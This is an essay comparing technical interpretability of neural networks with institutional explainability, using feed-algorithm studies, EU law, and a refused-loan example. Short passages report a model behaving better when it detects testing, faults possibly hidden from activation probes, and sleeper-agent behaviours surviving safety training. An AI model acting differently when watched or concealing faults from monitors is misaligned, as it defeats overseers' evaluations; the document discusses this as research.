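In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's algorithm without needing its code. In February 2023, weeks before Twitter released the code, they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each user, those the algorithm had chosen and those the user would have seen in chronological order. The users then answered questions about both sets.

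Among political posts, 62% of those selected by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Users liked the algorithm's posts slightly better overall, but they didn't prefer its political ones. Since each person saw both versions at about the same time, the ranking is the likely cause of the differences. The study can't show which part of the software produced them, and it describes a system that X has since replaced.

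A longer experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but those who switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction. This is probably because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The effect would have been hard to predict from the code alone, because it depends on how users respond to the feed.

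### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires every online platform that recommends content, except those run by the smallest firms, to state in plain language the main criteria it uses and why some count for more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, assess the risks their systems create for society, pay for an annual independent audit, and explain the design and logic of their algorithms to regulators who ask. These rules don't require a platform to publish its code or to tell a user why a particular post appeared.

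The Act also lets researchers request data that is already public on a platform. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data too, if they are studying risks to the EU.

Enforcement has so far dealt more with access and design than with explanations. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X 120 million euros, the first fine under the Act, over misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. The fine didn't concern how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of the platform's recommendation system, including the switch to Grok. In February it provisionally found that TikTok's design, including its personalised feed, was addictive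 and broke the law.

Users have gone to court too. In October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, and to stop the apps from switching them back.

Platforms' internal data could be more informative than any release of code. Platforms constantly run experiments that compare how different groups of users respond to two versions of a feed, and the EU's rules include the results among the data that researchers may request. Milli and colleagues had to run a small version of such an experiment from outside the platform, with 806 people.

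## Where the two senses meet and where they part

Platforms test what a feed does to people by showing some of them a different version, much as researchers test what a neuron does by running the network with that neuron's activation changed. This similarity suggests that the technical and wider senses of interpretability might describe one problem, and that people who study networks and people who study institutions could share methods.

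### The case for one problem

The argument has three premises:

1. Large neural networks and large social systems both produce their results by processes that nobody designed as a whole and nobody can survey.
2. To understand such a process is to have an account of it that is short enough to follow and accurate enough to rely on.
3. If two kinds of process present the same obstacle, and people want the same sort of account of both, then methods that work on one should work on the other, and limits on one should apply to the other.

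Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, defends something close to the first premise in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He calls neural networks "emergent orders", organised systems that develop without a central organiser. He found the idea in the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets and extends it to crystals, evolution and the brain. Such systems arise from a long search for whatever works, so there is no particular reason people should be able to understand the result. Ball says researchers can measure everything inside a network with perfect precision and still not understand it. He concludes that laws requiring perfect explainability are unlikely to age well, and that policymakers should expect less explainability from complex systems in general.

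Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, start from the social side. They compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which condense more information than anyone could handle into incomplete but useful summaries. Markets do this through prices, states do it through statistics and categories, and language models summarize an enormous body of text. They conclude that social scientists and computer scientists should work together to study how the models affect society, but that work doesn't require using the same methods to explain a model and a ministry.

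### Crystals, prices and judges

The first premise is true of most large networks and markets, but it explains less than Ball thinks. Crystals are on his own list of emergent orders, and physicists understand them well, so the lack of a designer can't be what makes a system hard to understand. Designed systems can also be hard to understand. Somebody appointed the members of a bank's loan committee and wrote its rules, but a refused applicant may still have no idea how it decided.

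Ball also relies on computational irreducibility, an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. Wolfram thinks that machine learning gets much of its power from such processes, and that developers who insisted on understandable methods would probably lose that power.

The network that adds on a 113-hour clock is a small counterexample to irreducibility. Nobody designed its method, yet researchers could replace most of its neurons with short formulas. How much of a large model is like that is an open question. Where irreducibility does exist, it is a much bigger obstacle to studying markets than to studying models. A lender that has no shortcut for predicting its model can still run it on an applicant and look at the score, but nobody can run a market ahead of time to see what it will do.

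One problem with the second premise is that a summary can be useful without explaining anything. Farrell and colleagues point out, following Hayek, that buyers and producers don't need to understand the economy as long as they know the price. If the price of copper doubles, a builder can switch to another metal without knowing whether a mine has flooded or a new industry has started buying. Since the price lets the builder act without an explanation, it can't itself be the explanation. Markets and models both produce summaries, but that similarity doesn't show how to explain either.

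In both senses, a simplified description can leave out the source of danger. Before 2008, central banks followed the financial economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building up. Someone who understands a model through a short list of labelled features runs the same risk. The problem may be even harder with models, because people devised every category on a government form, whereas the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that some of the summaries a language model uses internally may not correspond to any human concept.

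The more serious fault in the second premise is that people often want a justification for a decision rather than an accurate account of how it was made. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. Suppose a judge settles on a verdict because of a hunch. The appeal court will ignore the hunch and examine the reasons in the written judgment. It would have no use for a complete record of the judge's brain activity, even though that record would explain the verdict.

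### The comparison in detail

The third premise depends on how similar the two kinds of system are to someone who wants to study them, and here the differences are large:

| | A trained network | An institution or market |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The owner can read every weight and activation | Much of what matters, such as people's intentions, leaves no record |
| Intervention | Researchers can overwrite one activation and leave the rest alone | Officials can change a rule, but people then adjust to it |
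| Repetition | Researchers can run the same input again with one change | The same day never comes back |
| Reaction to study | Reading the weights doesn't alter them | People behave differently once they know what someone is measuring |
| Usual audience | Developers and auditors | The people affected, courts and voters |
| Standard of success | The account predicts what happens after a change | People can also judge the reasons and challenge them |

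The most important difference is probably that researchers can rerun a network exactly. Activation patching depends on this, because it reruns the network with one number altered, while nobody can rerun the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Experiments on institutions are possible, as the studies of Twitter's feed show, but they usually give weaker answers. Researchers could, for example, send a loan committee 2,000 made-up applications and include two missed payments in a randomly chosen half. If the committee refused 400 of those 1,000 and 300 of the others, missed payments would have raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points, and at least about 100 of the 400 refused applications would have been approved without them. The experiment couldn't show which ones. If a network made the decisions, researchers could find out for any application by rerunning the network once without the missed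 payments.

Only the network has this advantage. Suppose an AI agent spends a morning trading in a live market. Its developers can restore the model to its state at nine o'clock, but they can't restore the other traders, so they can rerun the agent only against a recording or a simulation. As models act more in the world, more of their behaviour has to be studied the way we study people and institutions, without exact reruns.

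The contrast in how systems react to study also needs qualifying, although people certainly do react. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes how senior Chinese officials rewarded provincial administrators for growth in local GDP. The administrators found ways to improve the statistics, and their superiors looked for measures that were harder to fake. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain elevator owners bought grain by grade, then mixed just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it as a higher grade.

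Reading a network's weights doesn't change them, but a model can detect from the wording of its input that it is being tested and behave better as a result, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Researchers could discover this because measuring activations doesn't alter the computation, so the model had no sign of the measurement to detect. Developers could lose this advantage if they trained a model until a probe on its activations stopped flagging a fault. The model might keep the fault in a form the probe misses, much as a province can report excellent statistics while its problems remain.

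The first row of the table, on access, is true only of a model's owner. An outsider may be able to learn more about a government office than about a commercial model. For example, India's right-to-information law defines information to include the state's "decision-making processes", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The two senses have different kinds of standards for success. Two people can agree on every step by which a bank reached its decision and still disagree about whether it treated the applicant fairly, and no further experiment on the bank or its model would settle their disagreement.

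The argument that the two senses are one problem is about half right. Anyone who wants to know what caused a result can use the same habits on a network or a ministry: change one thing where possible, distrust an account that merely sounds right, and expect several accounts to fit the same records. Experts still disagree about the 2010 crash, and the tiny XOR network had tens of thousands of explanations that passed the tests. But institutions can't be studied with the exactness that comes from rerunning a model, and the technical methods don't show whether a decision was justified.

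### Two versions of the refused loan

The applicant with two missed payments can show how far apart the two senses are. Suppose her bank uses the two-neuron network from the start, so that anyone can work out exactly why she scored −0.26. Rerunning it with different data turns up three changes, any of which would have got her the loan:

- one missed payment instead of two, for a score of 0.91;
- two years at her address instead of one, for a score of 0.04;
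- an income of 77,100 dollars instead of 40,000, for a score just above zero.

The applicant asks why a second year at the same address should make such a difference, and nobody at the bank knows. The bank bought the network from a supplier and never checked whether people who have recently moved are worse at repaying. It chose zero as the cutoff score for lending because zero is a round number.

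This bank satisfies the technical sense completely but not the wider sense, because the weights don't show how the bank came to lend this way. A good journalist could find that out, perhaps by discovering that a rival had bought the same network a month before. The applicant would then understand everything that caused her refusal, from the purchase onward, but she still wouldn't have a justification for it, because there isn't one.

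Now suppose the bank uses a transformer with billions of weights, and nobody can explain how it scores anyone. Before adopting it, the bank tested it on past loans, compared refusal rates between groups, and published the results. The bank lends when it expects fewer than 10% of similar applicants to default, and its directors have defended that figure in public. Among past borrowers with her score, 14% defaulted, so the bank refuses her. When she appeals, a loan officer with the power to reverse the decision goes through her file, finds that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake, and approves the loan.

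This bank is not interpretable in the technical sense. It does well in the wider sense, because she can find out which rule the bank followed, what evidence it used, who is responsible, and how to get a mistake corrected. The bank can also justify its policy, at least to people who accept 10% as a reasonable limit.

Its justification still depends on facts about the model. Suppose the bank promises that ethnicity plays no part in its decisions. The model might infer ethnicity from an applicant's postcode and surname, which would make the promise false without the directors or the loan officer knowing. The bank can investigate this without a complete circuit diagram by rerunning thousands of applications with different postcodes and surnames to see whether the scores change, though it could miss a combination of clues it hadn't thought of. Such technical work can support a justification or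 undermine it, as the exact explanation did at the first bank by drawing attention to a rule that nobody could defend.

An applicant whose file contains a mistake is better off at the second bank, but a regulator looking for hidden discrimination might prefer the first because its entire model is short enough to fit on a postcard.

### What the Court of Justice requires

European law calls for interpretability in both senses. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave people a right to an explanation. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts, sceptics pointed out that Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, not a right to an explanation, which is mentioned only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017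 that this was the wrong question because the GDPR's rights, taken together, required an explanation in practice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the matter in favour of a right to an explanation, based on the right of access to information about automated decisions. A phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that her credit wasn't very good. But the agency sent her information showing that her credit was very good, and told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling on the ground that the agency had done enough.

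She went to another Austrian court, whose expert proposed that the agency hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard, which requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the company can't excuse itself by saying that the calculation is too complicated. The word "actually" makes this a demand for a faithful explanation, in much the sense that machine-learning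 researchers use the term. But the court's purpose was institutional, because the explanation is mainly meant to let the person give her point of view and contest the decision.

The court added that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The first bank's list of three changes is this kind of explanation. The second bank could produce a similar list by rerunning its transformer with different data, so it could probably comply without finding out how the model works. The weakness of such lists is that someone has to choose what goes on them. If the bank tells the applicant only about the 77,100 dollars, she may give up, even though staying at the same address for another year would have been enough.

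The right covers decisions made solely by automated means. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that in 2023 the court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The right can therefore apply to credit agencies even though they only supply the score.

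Górski would go further and read the right to an explanation as including a legal justification. Technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can use, Górski argues, so a company can comply formally without the right having any real effect. In Górski's example, an applicant learns that being 55 counted against her and that the lender would have accepted her at 50. She can't act on this by becoming younger, but she can use it as strong evidence of age discrimination, and the lender then has to show that the rule is lawful.

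The judgment partly supports this reading, because a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But the court asked for what the company actually applied, which is a question of fact, and a lender might have excellent reasons for a rule it never used. The justification must therefore be given in addition to a faithful explanation, as Górski also holds, and not instead of it.

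### A right that mostly hasn't started

The EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever made a decision with a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The question about the system's role concerns the institution. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, provided the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects and the affected person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

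Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, left the article unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides about the original proposal, had already pointed out that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has a duty to explain anything under Article 86 before then.

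Even after December 2027, the right will have large gaps. The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use by then, unless their design changes significantly. A private company that keeps an old system as it is may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under the article. (For systems meant for public authorities, the deadline is August 2030.)

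The refused applicant may not be able to use Article 86, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides it for credit scoring. The directive entitles a borrower to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. Because of the words "only to the extent", Article 86 could still apply to anything the directive doesn't cover, but the applicant would do better to begin with the directive and the GDPR.

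### Who gets to look inside

A right to an explanation usually means an explanation from the company that made the decision, and somebody has to be able to check that explanation. Outsiders mostly can't do this for the leading commercial models, because they can send prompts and read replies, but the weights and activations stay with the developer.

Moller argues in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that this changes what outsiders study as well as how much. Researchers drop questions that would require looking inside a model and settle for testing its behavior from the outside, so interpretability becomes "shallow for outsiders and deep for insiders". The people who can explain a model then gain authority over how everyone else thinks about it, and they often work for the company that sells it. Moller's examples include an Anthropic post, with a "Try Claude" button at the top,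 about emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On this view, almost every major result comes with two claims: a scientific claim that the researchers have found a certain mechanism, and a further claim that the model is therefore knowable and its makers are the right people to trust with it. Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents" showed that a model can keep hidden behaviours through ordinary safety training, and a later paper presented probes that detect them. Moller grants that research programmes often develop like this and that none of it makes the science wrong. But if the worst dangers are invisible from outside, the public comes to depend on the people who can detect them.

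The objection is a good one, although some of the evidence is more mixed than it suggests. Anthropic published the finding that Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it was less aware of being tested, even though this was bad publicity. But the finding also supports Moller, because nobody without access to the model's activations could have made it or can repeat it. Outsiders also do a lot of in-depth work on models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen. Their findings may not hold for closed models, but the work does let them check whether a method is sound.

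Some of these outsiders have a commercial interest. Moller points out that firms such as Goodfire, which present themselves as interpreters of models rather than builders, are still selling the idea that the right experts can make a model understandable.

A company may also refuse access to protect its secrets. In the Austrian case, the credit agency said that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Under a similar rule for research on closed models, a regulator or a court, rather than the developer, would decide how much outsiders may see.
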